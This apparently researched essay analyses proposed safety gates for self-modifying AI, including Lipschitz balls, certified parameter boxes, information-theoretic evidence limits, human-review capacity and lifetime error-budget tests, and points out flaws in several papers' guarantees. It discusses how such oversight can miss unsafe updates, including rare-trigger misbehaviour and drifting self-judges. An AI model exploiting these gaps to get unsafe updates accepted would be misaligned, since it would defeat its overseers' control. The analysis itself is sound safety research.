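| 17,408 | 8.5 | 6,533 | 0.024 | 0.00003 |

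Every controller that Scrivens sampled from the balls was safe, at all seven sizes. He calls δ = 0 unconditional up to 17,408 parameters, based on the calculated values. The calculation follows how a small parameter change grows along the centre's own paths, which gives the slope only at the centre. A complete proof must also bound the slope at every other point in the ball, and his appendix doesn't set out that step. For one 240-parameter controller, he also derived a much cruder bound on L of 3,227 from Grönwall's inequality, a standard limit on how fast solutions of differential equations drift apart.

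Scrivens attributes the gap between the two columns of L to slack in the calculation, but some of it may come from the sampling, which underestimates L more as the number of directions grows. The choice of column greatly affects how large an update the gate can accept. Using the estimated radii, he reports that the random change the ball tolerates in each parameter shrinks roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. With the calculated radii, the tolerable change falls about 4,000-fold between the smallest network and the largest, to roughly 0.0000002 per parameter. The largest networks therefore cannot have both the stronger guarantee and the more useful radius.

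Depth makes the problem harder. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a limit on how far a network's output can move when its parameters change. The limit contains the factor

(2 × C × B × w)ʰ,

where h is the number of hidden layers, w is the width of the widest layer, B bounds the size of the parameters and C bounds the slope of the activation function. With C = B = 1 and layers 100 units wide, every extra layer multiplies the limit by 200. Real networks may be much less sensitive than this, but a gate with a proved radius has to use what someone can prove.

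Scrivens offers a formula for transformers, the type of network behind language models. His derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the amount that all the later layers could magnify a change, but his final check and the values he computes from it omit these factors. If each of 27 later layers could double a change, the missing factor for the first layer would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

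### Chaining one ball to the next

A system that stays in one ball soon stops improving, so Scrivens lets the ball move. The system starts from a verified centre, estimates L, sets the radius and proposes a series of improvements. The gate accepts those inside the ball. The system then takes the best-scoring accepted version, and the oracle checks it again. If it is safe with some margin, it becomes the next centre, with a new margin, L and radius.

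On the robot, ten balls of 50 steps each raised performance by an average of 10.4% over five random seeds. In the run that Scrivens describes in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius from 0.050 to 0.007.

The results looked better on Reacher, the simulated arm, with a controller of 496 parameters. Over ten balls the average reward rose by 4.31, with no false acceptances on any of five seeds, and the controller moved about 17 times the radius of the first ball. Scrivens had defined a safe controller as one with an average reward of at least −20, so the system was improving the same number that the oracle checked. The margin nearly doubled, which Scrivens calls remarkable, but a rise in average reward increases the margin by definition.

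He then added two circular obstacles to the arm's workspace, which separated safety from reward. In the run he reports in full, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005. The reward stopped rising at the sixth ball, and the last four moves took the controller only 0.014 further from its starting point. Optimisation had pushed the controller close to the safety boundary, leaving almost no room for the ball. A chain of balls can't take the controller further than the sum of their radii, so if the radii keep shrinking fast enough, even infinitely many accepted updates move it only a finite distance.

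One of the five seeds in this experiment produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. Scrivens also gives a mean of 1.4 per seed, which implies seven in all, and Scrivens's original public deposit of the paper contains no run data that would resolve the difference. By the proof, a false acceptance is impossible if m and L are right, so at least one of the 50 balls had a wrong margin or a wrong slope. The sampled slope is more likely to be wrong, though with a margin of 0.001, even a small error in either could cause a false acceptance.

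L may also be underestimated at each new centre, and the chances of this add up against the risk budget just as a classifier's error rates do. Chaining can keep the total risk at zero only if every L is proved, and Scrivens's chains all used estimated values of L.

### Language models

Two experiments apply the ball to language models. Both use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

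For GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, Scrivens trained 147,456 parameters. He counted a model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. This tests competence, and a model can become harmful while predicting ordinary text as well as before. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated L of 0.168 gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of the parameter vector, so he used 2.53.

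Scrivens sampled 50 updates inside the smaller ball, all of them safe, and 100 outside it, of which 8 were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within 97 of the centre, the estimated L was too low, and the uncapped ball would have accepted an unsafe model. Inside the smaller ball, perplexity rose by no more than about 0.05, although an L of 0.168 allows a rise of 0.43 at its edge. The rise was small because the random changes had little effect, so it isn't evidence that L is tight, though Scrivens takes it as such.

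The larger experiment fine-tuned about 1.26 million of the 7.6 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The oracle tested the model on ten adversarial prompts. Over 200 training steps, the gate accepted 158 (79%) because they stayed inside the current ball. The oracle checked the other 42 and passed them all, and each became the centre of a new ball. A ball lasted about two steps early in training and about seven by the end. Scrivens estimates that skipping the oracle for steps inside the ball cut its running time from 100 minutes to 21.

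He then repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The ball accepted 151 steps, almost the same share as before. Of the 49 steps that went to the oracle, 20 failed. The oracle rated the final model unsafe, with a score of 0.98.

Scrivens concludes that the guarantee of δ = 0 holds whatever oracle the gate uses. The final rating is hard to reconcile with that. Under the chaining procedure, the model in use is always either a centre that the oracle has passed or a point inside such a centre's ball. For the final model to fail the oracle, either the run must have departed from the procedure by keeping a version the oracle had rejected, or the gate must have accepted an unsafe update inside the ball, which would put δ above zero. Scrivens doesn't say which happened.

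The experiment also did not measure δ. Scrivens counts 7,550 prompt evaluations as saved, which is 151 accepted steps times 50 prompts, so the oracle never tested those steps. Similarly, "zero detected violations" in the first run covers only the 42 steps that the oracle tested, not the 158 that were accepted because they fell inside the ball.

The radius looks wrong. The score appears to be the share of prompts that the model handles safely, since 0.98 is 49 out of 50. Scrivens set the margin to 1.0, the whole score, and divided it by an estimated L of 90.59 to get a radius of 0.011. But the 50-prompt oracle fails a model that gets one prompt wrong, so the margin is at most 0.02, and the same formula gives a radius fifty times smaller. A share of prompts also changes in jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A valid argument would need a smooth property of the model, a bound on how fast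 that property changes, and a proof that the model handles every prompt safely while the property stays within its limits.

The ten-prompt oracle passed every model it checked, while the longer list found failures in two-fifths of its checks. A ball extends the oracle's verdict on the central model to its neighbours, so if the oracle misses a failure at the centre, the gate will miss it throughout the ball.

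### Certified boxes

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gate that calculates its safe region instead of estimating slopes. Each parameter gets its own interval, and together the intervals form a box around the verified model. The method passes these intervals through the network, layer by layer, to find the worst output that any model in the box could give on each test example. It enlarges the box as far as it can while keeping the worst-case accuracy above a chosen level. When an update would leave the box, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed point, so part of the change is kept.

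The guarantee concerns accuracy on new examples from the same source, so it must allow for the chance that the test set is unrepresentative. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires the measured worst-case accuracy to exceed the chosen level by 1.2 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker than certainty, but it applies beyond a fixed list of examples.

On a sequence of five tasks in recognising handwritten digits, the method was competitive with established ways of preventing a network from forgetting earlier tasks, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. The experiments on colour photographs fine-tuned only the last layer of a pre-trained network. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and in a deep network the early layers may have almost no freedom to change. The boxes grew during optimisation, but later growth went mainly to parameters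 that hardly affected the output, so the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task came early.

For successive tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep the model within the overlap of all the boxes so far. This protects every earlier task, but the overlap can only shrink, which gradually uses up the room for change. Chaining avoids this by drawing a new region around each new centre, but each new region requires another oracle run.

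### Where the advantage comes from

Scrivens sees a structural difference between the ball and classifiers. He argues that if safe and unsafe updates overlap, a classifier with δ = 0 must also have a true acceptance rate of zero. The ball has δ = 0 but still accepts some safe updates.

But the ball is also an acceptance region, like a classifier's. If it contains only safe points, unsafe updates never land in it, so the overlap that his theorem assumes is missing in parameter space. He assumes overlap for a classifier that uses a short list of features computed from the parameters, but he lets the ball verifier use the parameters themselves. A classifier whose only feature is the distance from θ₀, with a threshold at r, would be identical to the ball verifier.

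The ball test uses better evidence than the classifiers did. It uses every parameter, the location of a model known to be safe, that model's distance to the nearest obstacle, and a limit L on the slope. Together, that one distance and L are enough to show that every model inside the ball is safe, so the likelihood ratio there is infinite. The classifiers, including those that received all 240 parameters, were trained only on the oracle's "safe" or "unsafe" label for each example and did not have L to help locate the boundary.

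Scrivens is right that the two gates can fail in different ways. Better mathematics could correct a wrong L, while no amount of training removes overlap from a fixed set of features. But a developer can also choose different features, so the useful question is what information the gate has about each update.

The updates also differed in size. The classifiers evaluated random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, about 19% of which were safe. Such a change moves the controller by about 0.155, or 21 times the ball's radius. The ball accepted none of the 200 updates in a run at this scale.

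The 500 acceptances came at a scale of 0.00033, thirty times smaller. (Scrivens's appendix gives an acceptance rate of about half at that scale, but for a radius of 0.0073 his formula gives nearly 100%, and the rate falls to half at a scale of 0.00047.) At 0.00033 practically every proposal falls inside the ball, where every controller is safe if L is valid, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record. Scrivens writes that when all reachable changes are safe, "no gate is needed at all". So when he compares 87 acceptances in a million updates for a classifier with about 500,000 for the ball, he is comparing a hard task with a much easier one.

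A fairer comparison would count oracle runs. Moving the 240-parameter controller by 0.155 takes a chain of at least 22 balls of radius 0.0073, and each centre needs its own oracle run and its own estimate of L. The first estimate required simulating 300 trial changes. Running the oracle directly on random updates of size 0.155 would find a safe one after about five attempts on average, although that update might not improve the controller. The ball saves work when the proposer's steps are already small compared with a valid radius and many of them fit around each centre. Fine-tuning often takes such steps, but nobody has yet proved a usefully large radius for models as large as those being fine-tuned.

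## A gate viewed as a communication channel

A gate acts as a noisy channel from an update's true safety label to a verdict. Treating it this way gives a lower limit on the evidence the gate needs for each update, whether that evidence comes from reading parameters, running tests or asking a person. To keep accepting half of the safe updates, the gate needs evidence for each update that grows with the logarithm of the number of updates.

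### The evidence each update needs

Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, of the evidence from safe updates relative to the evidence from unsafe ones. By the data-processing inequality, processing the evidence cannot increase K. To see why this holds for a gate's verdict, let L be the probability of a piece of evidence under safe updates divided by its probability under unsafe ones. K is the average of L × ln L over unsafe updates. A verdict groups many pieces of evidence together, which replaces their separate values of L with an average. Because x ln x is convex, averaging these values first cannot increase K.

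Only two outcomes remain after the verdict, so the inequality becomes

TPR × ln(TPR/δ) + (1 − TPR) × ln((1 − TPR)/(1 − δ)) ≤ K.

The left side includes (1 − TPR) × ln(1/(1 − δ)), which is never negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives

TPR × ln(1/δ) ≤ K + h(TPR),

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the binary entropy in nats, which never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose the gate must judge N updates with a risk budget B. It allows each update an error rate of B/N and aims to accept half of the safe ones. Then

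K ≥ ½ ln(N/B) − ln 2.

Multiplying the number of updates by 100 adds 2.3 nats to this minimum.

To convert nats into test runs, we can consider a test on which safe and unsafe updates score one-tenth of a standard deviation apart on average. Each sample supplies 0.005 nats, about as much as a question that safe candidates answer correctly 55% of the time and unsafe ones 50% of the time. Averaging m independent samples raises the separation to Δ = 0.1 × √m, and the gate accepts half of the safe updates when Δ = −Φ⁻¹(δ). The table gives the results for normally distributed scores and a budget of B = 1.

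| Updates (N) | Minimum samples per update, from the inequality | Samples per update that the best gate needs | Samples over all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 320 | 540 | 54,000 |
| 10,000 | 780 | 1,400 | 14 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 2,300 | 2.3 billion |

The number of updates rises ten-thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, but the samples per update rise only about fourfold.

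Logarithmic growth is also enough for other kinds of independent samples. If the gate accepts only when the likelihood ratio is at least N/B, its δ can't exceed B/N, because the ratio averages 1 over unsafe updates. With many independent samples, the logarithm of the ratio for a safe update is usually close to K, so the gate accepts about half of the safe updates once K reaches ln(N/B), which is roughly twice the minimum. All-or-nothing evidence can reach the minimum, for example if half of the safe updates come with a certificate that unsafe updates almost never have.

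A system with no planned end can use the same method. Under the earlier schedule of 0.03/n², the gate needs about 350 samples for the first update, 1,180 for the tenth and 2,050 for the hundredth. With these samples, the gate can accept half of all safe updates forever, so it meets both dual conditions.

If the evidence is fixed, so that K stays the same at every update, TPR can be at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/δ), which falls to zero as δ does. This limit is weaker than the classifier theorem because it allows TPR to fall so slowly that its sum is still infinite. It is also loose when δ is small. For normal distributions with Δ = 1 and δ = one in a million, the inequality allows a TPR of about 5%, but the best gate reaches only 0.009%. However, the limit requires no assumption about the tails beyond a finite K.

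The sample counts depend heavily on the samples being independent. Suppose the errors of any two samples have a correlation of just 1%, perhaps because all the questions share an author or a grader. The separation after m samples is then 0.1 × √m / √(1 + 0.01 × (m − 1)), which never exceeds 1. At a δ of 1%, a gate with this evidence accepts at most 9.2% of safe updates, however many samples it uses. A classifier that reads a candidate's parameters also gains nothing by reading them again, because it gets the same numbers.

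The counts also assume that every unsafe update scores lower on the test. If an update misbehaves only on a rare trigger that the test never includes, its scores look like those of a safe update, so K is zero and more samples of the same test would not help detect it.

### The mutual-information bound

Scrivens gives a different limit, based on the mutual information between the safety label and the verdict. If I is the total of this information over N updates, then

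TPR₁ + … + TPR_N ≤ δ₁ + … + δ_N + √(2 × N × I).

Scrivens first uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ if their divergence is small. For a single update with mutual information Iₙ, this gives TPRₙ ≤ δₙ + √(2 × Iₙ). Summing this over all updates and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the square roots gives the bound on the total.

The single-update step assumes that half of the proposals are unsafe. Mutual information compares the joint distribution of label and verdict with the distribution they would have if they were independent. Scrivens puts the distance between these two distributions at |TPR − δ|/2. If a share p of proposals is unsafe, the distance is 2p(1 − p) × |TPR − δ|, which equals Scrivens's figure only at p = 1/2.

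To find the general factor, let a = (1 − p) × TPR + p × δ be the overall acceptance rate. The mutual information is the average divergence between the verdicts for each label and the verdicts overall. Pinsker's inequality puts these divergences at no less than 2(TPR − a)² for safe updates and 2(δ − a)² for unsafe ones. Since TPR − a = p(TPR − δ) and a − δ = (1 − p)(TPR − δ), the weighted average gives

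Iₙ ≥ 2p(1 − p) × (TPR − δ)²,

and therefore

TPR ≤ δ + √(2 × Iₙ) / (2√(p(1 − p))).

The extra factor, 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), is 1 when half of the proposals are unsafe, 2.3 when 5% are, and 5.0 when 1% are. Without it, the bound can be false. For example, when 1% of proposals are unsafe, a perfect gate conveys 0.056 nats per update. The original formula would limit this gate's TPR to 33%, although it accepts every safe update.

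The bound is loose even with equal shares. For bell curves with Δ = 1 and a budget of 1, Scrivens calculates that it allows 7,463 acceptances in a million updates, while the exact ceiling is 87.

That calculation also starts from the information in the gate's verdicts, which a developer can't know without knowing the gate's error rates. A developer is more likely to know a limit on the evidence, such as C nats per update. The total I is then at most N × C, and the right side of the bound grows in proportion to N. With Δ = 1 and equal shares, the evidence carries about 0.11 nats per update, and the bound allows a TPR of 47% however small δ is. The bound therefore doesn't show that fixed evidence forces TPR towards zero as δ shrinks, which the divergence K does show.

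### Why average bits hide rare errors

Mutual information is an average over all proposals, so when unsafe proposals are rare, mistakes about them barely change it. Suppose again that 1% of updates are unsafe. A perfect gate conveys about 0.081 bits per update, which is all the uncertainty about whether an update is safe. A gate that accepts every safe update and a fraction δ = 1% of the unsafe ones conveys about 0.079 bits. Raising δ to 10% lowers the figure only to 0.069 bits.

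The gate with a δ of 1% therefore transmits about 98% as many bits as a perfect gate, but it would accept an average of 100 unsafe updates over a million updates.

The measure also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A gate that accepts no unsafe updates but wrongly rejects about one safe update in 4,700 conveys the same 0.079 bits as the gate with a δ of 1%. A developer with a strict risk budget would much prefer the gate that accepts no unsafe updates.

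For a fixed TPR, however, the divergence between the gate's verdicts on safe and unsafe updates grows without limit as δ approaches zero, so each further tenfold reduction in δ requires a noticeably larger divergence. Knowing that a gate "captures 98% of the available information" is therefore little help in judging whether it can stay within a risk budget, so a developer needs the acceptance rates for safe and unsafe updates separately.

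### People as channels

The evidence often comes from people, who can take in and express only so much. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) models human feedback as two channels in a row. What people want, U, shapes an internal judgement, H, which shapes the feedback they give, Y. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can carry no more information about U than the narrower of the two stages lets through. Cao calls the average of this limit the total capacity, C. Unlike ordinary channel capacity, it depends on how often people have each goal.

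Cao's lower bound on error uses Fano's inequality, which converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose U is equally likely to be any of M possible targets. Each target has one suitable action, whose loss is at most ε under that target and at least ε + g under any other. Then

average loss ≥ (ε + g) × (1 − (C + ln 2)/ln M),

or zero if the right side is negative. As an example, take 1,024 targets, which is ten bits of uncertainty, and score each action simply as right or wrong. If the feedback carries four bits, the error rate is at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 50%. Getting it down to 1% would take at least 8.9 bits.

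The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't push the error below this floor. This holds in the model because each example has its own target and only one piece of feedback. If many people gave independent feedback about the same target, their combined information would lower the floor. Asking one person to repeat a settled judgement would help less, because repetition can correct errors in how they expressed the judgement but not errors in the judgement itself.

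For a plain safety verdict, the formula gives no limit. There are only two targets, "safe" and "unsafe", so ln M equals ln 2 and the right side is never above zero. A sharper form of Fano's inequality does give a limit. If safe and unsafe updates are equally common and a reviewer supplies half a bit per update, the average error rate is at least 11%, as with the bad telephone line. This limit applies to the average over both kinds of error and sets no separate limit on δ.

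Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which estimates how much worse a trained model may do on new data than on its training data. With m examples, the allowance for new data is

√((KL + ln(1/η)) / (2m)),

where KL measures how far training has moved the model from a starting distribution chosen in advance, and η is the probability that the bound fails. Cao proves that KL is on average at most m × C plus some further terms. Putting that limit into the formula makes the allowance at least √(C/2), however many examples there are. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so once C exceeds 2 nats (2.9 bits), this version of the ceiling rules nothing out.

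Extra capacity therefore lowers Cao's floor but raises the ceiling. The original PAC-Bayes bound could still be useful for a particular training run, whose KL may be much smaller than the limit. The floor and the ceiling describe the same risk only if the training data come from the M-target problem used for the floor and the loss measured on feedback matches the true loss on average.

Cao suggests that once a model has learned everything useful in the feedback, further training fits quirks of the people who gave it, which could explain why models flatter users or exploit flaws in their rewards. The mathematics allows for this, but Cao doesn't test it experimentally or measure any person's capacity.

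Some measurements of human checking exist. Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, cite two randomised trials of journal peer review in which a single reviewer detected 21% to 30% of errors. They calculate that reducing the miss rate to 5% would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers. They also sampled 60 accepted changes from each of four large open-source software projects and found an average of about 1.3 reviewers per change.

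The number of reviewers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of updates here too. If each reviewer independently misses 70% of flaws, k reviewers all miss a given flaw with probability 0.7ᵏ. For 10,000 updates and a budget of 1, δ must be 0.01%, which takes 26 reviewers. A million updates would take 39. Reviewers with the same training probably miss many of the same flaws, so the real numbers would be higher. Detection rates for journal articles also may not carry over to changes in an AI system.

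### A limited review budget

Reviewers may not have time to look at everything. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, considers a person who can review only a fraction b of an AI system's outputs. Azevedo represents the system as a binary symmetric channel, which flips "right" to "wrong" and "wrong" to "right" equally often. The error rate is ε₀ without review and ε₁ with it, and the capacity is

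C(b) = (1 − b) × (1 − H(ε₀)) + b × (1 − H(ε₁)) bits per task.

In one example, the system is right 80% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its mistakes, so the error rate is 20% without review and 6% with it. The capacity is 0.28 bits with no review, 0.48 bits if the reviewer checks half of the outputs, and 0.67 bits if they check all of them.

The proof assumes that the reviewer picks outputs at random, without regard to the task or earlier results, and records which ones they reviewed. Azevedo leaves open the case in which reviewers learn where to look, as a competent reviewer probably would.

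The capacity theorem also states that errors can be made arbitrarily rare at any transmission rate below capacity, but this guarantee doesn't apply to a safety gate. It depends on a sender spreading each message over a long block of symbols, with enough redundancy for the receiver to correct mistakes. Nobody can encode an update's true safety label this way before sending it through the gate. The gate can only test the same update again, and each repetition uses up more of the budget.

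Azevedo proves that the capacity of a chain of reviewed stages is at most that of its weakest stage. He adds that a chain of binary channels can reach this limit with end-to-end coding, but this is false if the stages simply pass on what they receive. Two stages that each flip 10% of their inputs have individual capacities of 0.53 bits, but together they flip 18% and have a capacity of only 0.32 bits. Exceeding that would require correcting the first stage's errors before the message enters the second.

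A simpler calculation in *Minimal Oversight* shows how much review a quality target can require. Suppose a system is right 55% of the time, a reviewer catches 65% of its mistakes, and 80% of the outputs must be right. The required share of reviewed outputs is

(0.80 − 0.55) / ((1 − 0.55) × 0.65) = 0.85.

Even reviewing everything would raise quality only to 84%, so no review budget could achieve 90% with that system and that reviewer.

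A safety gate's δ and TPR depend on how it handles updates that nobody reviews. Azevedo's system delivers unreviewed outputs. If a gate accepted unreviewed updates in the same way and people reviewed 85% of updates, its δ would be at least 15%, and it would use up a risk budget of 1 within seven updates. If the gate instead held back every unreviewed update, the shortage of reviewers would limit TPR to 85% but wouldn't raise δ. Holding updates back is the better default when a mistaken acceptance does far more harm than a delay.

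Review can also hide how often the proposer fails, which Azevedo calls masking. In one of his examples, an agent's success rate is 67% before correction and 90% after, so a developer who looked only at corrected results would overestimate the agent's own success rate by about a third. Similarly, a developer who sees only accepted updates can learn little about the share of proposals that are unsafe, and so should record what the proposer submitted as well as what the gate accepted.

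Neither Cao nor Azevedo models self-modification. In Cao's model, people's goals and their ability to express them stay fixed. Azevedo lets quality drift, and divides a system's spare quality by its rate of decline to estimate how long it can run unattended, but that rate is constant regardless of which outputs the reviewer accepts. In a self-modifying system, an accepted update could make later updates harder to review, or help the proposer learn what the reviewer overlooks. The reviewer's catch rate would then fall over time, and a capacity measured at the start would overstate the later capacity.

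### A system that judges itself

A developer short of reviewers might let the system judge its own updates. Suppose X is a standard outside the system, such as what its users would accept, and Zₜ is the state of the system after t updates. If the system generates its own training data and uses no outside signal, its next state depends on X only through its present state. The data-processing inequality then gives

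I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

The system may change a great deal, but it can't gain information about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive this for language models that train on their own output. They also show that an outside signal S raises the limit to

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ),

where the last term is the information that S adds about X beyond what the system already has. Random choices inside the system add nothing to this limit, although they can supply a wider range of candidates for an outside signal to choose from.

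Li and Lu support their view that a gate must lie outside the system it controls with the closed-loop inequality, which they credit to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The data-processing inequality is much older, and Finzi and colleagues restate it to question the conclusions people draw from it. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, so in one sense AlphaZero gained no information, but working out those moves from the rules takes an enormous amount of computation.

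Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption of unlimited computing power. Mutual information counts everything an observer could deduce, however long it would take. They define a measure for observers with limited computing power, and under this measure a deterministic process can create information. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the output of three simple rules for updating a row of cells. The models learned one rule almost at once, made no progress on another, and kept improving on the third as they received more computation.

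The closed-loop argument therefore assumes that nothing correlated with the standard enters the loop after the start. It also assumes that the system's information includes everything that follows from what it holds, whether or not the system can compute it. The second assumption matters for safety because more computation can make the system's judgements more accurate, for instance by finding proofs, if the standard is a formal specification that the system already holds. But computation can't supply facts the system lacks, such as how a new group of users will react, if the standard depends on them.

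The argument also doesn't show that a self-judging gate must run out of information. The rules of chess fit on a page and can determine the legality of any number of moves. Similarly, a system that started with a complete and correct safety standard could apply it to any number of updates. But if the standard contains a mistake, the system has no new evidence with which to find it and may keep accepting every update that the mistake wrongly allows.

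Li, Sun and Deng describe a case of drift from their own work. They trained a model to infer a set of criteria and judge whether responses met them. In each round, it learned from its own earlier judgements. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them every round until it rejected nearly all of them. The inequality only rules out a gain in information, so it doesn't predict the direction of drift. A gate that drifted this way would stop improvement, while drift in the other direction would let unsafe updates through.

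*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proves that the learning gain per round can't rise in a closed loop if neither the size of the model's change nor the change in entropy grows from one round to the next. The gain here is the sum of those two quantities, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions. New outside data can violate the conditions and let the gain rise again.

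*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) holds that a self-improving system needs some channel through which its current model can be proved wrong. Human feedback, a program that runs the candidate's code, and an experiment in the physical world would all count.

Li and colleagues recommend a fixed outside judge, because a judge that changes along with the system may stop being independent of it. But by their formula, a fixed set of written criteria can add at most I(X; S | Z₀) of information over the system's whole life, and rereading the criteria adds nothing once the system has absorbed them. A fixed procedure that tests each candidate afresh can keep supplying information, because each run may reveal something about that candidate that the system could not have worked out for itself.

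## A statistical test with a lifetime error budget

A gate that tests every candidate update needs a standard of evidence for each test. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Statistical Gödel Machine, a gate that divides one risk budget among all the tests it will ever run. It is named after the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003 as a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Nobody can supply such proofs for a network trained on noisy data, so SGM accepts statistical evidence instead. Its lifetime guarantee is sound and assumes almost nothing about the proposer. But the guarantee covers only the average of a chosen score, and in simulations, enforcing it sometimes meant rejecting many useful updates while preventing little harm.

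### The protocol

The proposer may use any method and may learn from every earlier verdict. It usually screens its ideas on a few examples first. When a candidate looks promising, the gate opens a confirmation test, which in the version revised in September 2026 has four steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the score and the rule for accepting.
2. Reserve an error level for this test. The k-th test receives α_k = B/[k(k+1)], where B is the lifetime risk budget. (Wu and colleagues write δ for this budget.)
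3. Run both versions on the same freshly drawn tasks and record the difference in score on each.
4. Commit the candidate if it passes. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

With a budget B of 5%, the first test may err with probability 2.5%, the second with 0.83% and the tenth with 0.045%. The kth test has level B/[k(k+1)]. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K levels add up to B × (1 − 1/(K+1)), which never exceeds B. A failed test still uses up its level. Screening uses none of the budget, provided that the gate's decision does not depend on the screening data.

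An error here is a false commitment, which means accepting a candidate whose true average gain is zero or negative. So α_k limits the rate of falsely accepting candidates that are not improvements, rather than candidates that are unsafe.

### Why the total risk stays bounded

Consider everything that has happened before the k-th test, including all earlier proposals and verdicts. The test must satisfy one condition. Whatever that history was, if the frozen candidate is not an improvement, then

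P(accept | history) ≤ α_k.

Averaging over all possible histories, the probability of a false commitment at test k is at most α_k. The union bound then gives

P(at least one false commitment) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ B.

The proof does not require the tests to be independent. A proposer can study every past verdict without gaining an advantage, because it must fix the candidate before the gate draws the new evidence. If the scoring method also stays the same and each accepted candidate becomes the next incumbent, then an error budget of 5% gives at least a 95% chance that the incumbent's true score never falls. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem about the size of the improvement in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. If the sum of the error levels is small enough, the total improvement is very likely to be at least the sum of the gains that the individual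 tests certified.

Statisticians call this method error spending, or online Bonferroni correction. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, SGM made exactly the same decisions as standard error spending. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, identify two ways the method is stricter than necessary. Clearly harmful candidates pass much less often than α_k allows, and genuine improvements use up error levels even though accepting them can't be an error. Their strongest remedy removes much of this excess strictness, but it requires tests that are independent or depend only on recent tests. A proposer that learns from all its verdicts may break that requirement.

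Another of their methods works under any dependence between tests. After each acceptance, it passes that test's error level on to later tests. This doesn't raise the risk of ever making a false acceptance, because a correct acceptance uses none of that risk and errors after the first false one can't add to it. In simulations, the recycling helped noticeably only when the real effects were clustered at the start. A self-modifying system that finds its easiest improvements first might benefit.

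### Evidence as betting wealth

The result of a fixed-sample test is valid only once all the data are collected. If the gate checked the test after every pair and accepted at the first good result, a candidate with no real gain would eventually pass by luck. An e-value avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a gambler's wealth.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a simple version for agents that rewrite their own prompts. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of the current wealth on the candidate at each task. If only the candidate solves the task, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5, and if only the other version solves it, the wealth is multiplied by 0.5. These multipliers are the two likelihood ratios from the earlier pass-or-fail example. The gate accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error level of 5%. Eight wins in a row are enough, since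 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, and each loss takes almost two further wins to offset.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair or unfavourable, and no rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's average final wealth above 1. Suppose the gambler leaves on reaching 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average final wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. So the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the gate checks the results. This result is Ville's inequality. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that a test with a few planned looks can be more powerful than one that allows stopping at any time.

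In the 2025 version of SGM, wealth carried over from one candidate to the next, so the wealth gained in testing a good candidate could lead to a bad one being accepted. The revised simulations reset wealth to 1 at the start of each test.

### The cost of one more test

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size for any score whose paired differences lie between −1 and 1. With n pairs, the gate accepts if the observed average gain exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). A candidate with a true gain of g has an observed average more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n) below g with probability at most β. The true gain must cover both distances, so the gate accepts the candidate with probability at least 1 − β if

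n ≥ 2 × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / g².

The table applies this to a gain of 0.05 (five percentage points on a pass-or-fail score), with 90% power and a lifetime error budget of 5%.

| Test number | Error level | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 25,200 |

The thousandth test needs only 2.7 times as many pairs as the first, the same logarithmic growth as in the channel argument. The first thousand tests together need about 23 million pairs. A developer who committed in advance to at most a thousand tests could split the error budget equally among them and would need about 17 million pairs.

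The number of pairs needed depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of tests. Detecting a gain of 0.01 takes 25 times as many pairs, or about 236,000 at the first test.

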